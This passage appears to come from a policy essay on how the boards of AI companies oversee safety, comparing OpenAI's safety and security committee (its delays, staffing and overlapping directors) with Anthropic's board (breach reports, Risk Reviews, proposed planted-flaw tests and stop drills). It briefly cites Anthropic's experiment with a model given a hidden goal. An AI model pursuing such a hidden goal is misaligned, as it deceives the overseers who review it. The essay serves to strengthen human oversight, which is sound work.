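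This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever management sends it. It also shows why a board should count informal delays. But OpenAI has not published when or why the formal delays happened, or how many releases the committee reviewed. Two formal delays would be a rate of 20% if it reviewed ten releases, and 5% if it reviewed forty. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter.

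The committee's resources are a bigger concern. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that Kolter testified at the trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but those people work for the company the committee oversees. If the committee has to ask them for every document and explanation, it can hardly run an independent trace or an unannounced drill.

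This would be cheap to fix, since one assistant could run the six tests twice a year in a total of 34 working days. The committee would need more help to read the evidence before each decision. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to provide the nonprofit with staff and resources at no cost, but the contract that sets out this support is not public.

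Another weakness is that Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The other committee members therefore help to run the company whose models they may decide to delay. The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, which should reduce the conflict. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions the rule covers.

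OpenAI had until late October 2026 to ensure that at least one other director served only on the nonprofit's board. It had not done so by early September. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and they also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Anyone judging the committee now should check whether OpenAI has since appointed the required director and whether that director sits on the committee.

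The committee's job has grown since then. It should now also have access to safety cases for training runs, oversee the reviews at each stage and receive Transluce's complete findings. It should see more of the evidence directly, not just management's summaries, but its part-time members will also have much more to read.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing oversight. OpenAI could clarify this in the first annual report on its mission that the agreements require by publishing the number of releases the committee reviewed, the reason for each delay and the number of staff who work only for the committee.

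### What Anthropic's board can see

Anthropic's policy gives directors more regular information through the quarterly updates on suspected breaches. The company lets staff report anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and must document each report and its findings. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

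Anthropic's board could learn of a problem too late, because the company must notify it promptly only after confirming a report, and only if the breach involves a material safety risk. Suppose an employee reports that reviewers never received the monitoring logs for a model due for release next week. If the investigation takes a month, the board might first hear about the report after the launch. Boeing's 24-hour target has no such condition. Anthropic's board could ask to hear within a day about any allegation that affects a pending decision, even before anyone has investigated it.

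The yearly outside review could do part of the first test. But it covers only procedure, so a safety case with ten planted flaws could pass if everyone followed the procedure. The policy also commits the company to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, but doesn't specify who conducts them or whether the board sees the results.

Anthropic's directors can easily start tracing how a criticism was handled, because they receive the internal reviewers' comments with each Risk Report. A director could pick the most serious criticism, ask the reviewer who made it whether the reply was satisfactory, and check whether the evidence supports the reply. At least 200 employees read the unredacted report, so the board also has plenty of people to interview.

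The policy does not require stop drills or planted-flaw tests. However, Anthropic's experiment with a hidden goal was much like a planted-flaw test. The board could ask for a similar test of the people who review Risk Reports, in which they are given an old report with ten errors added.
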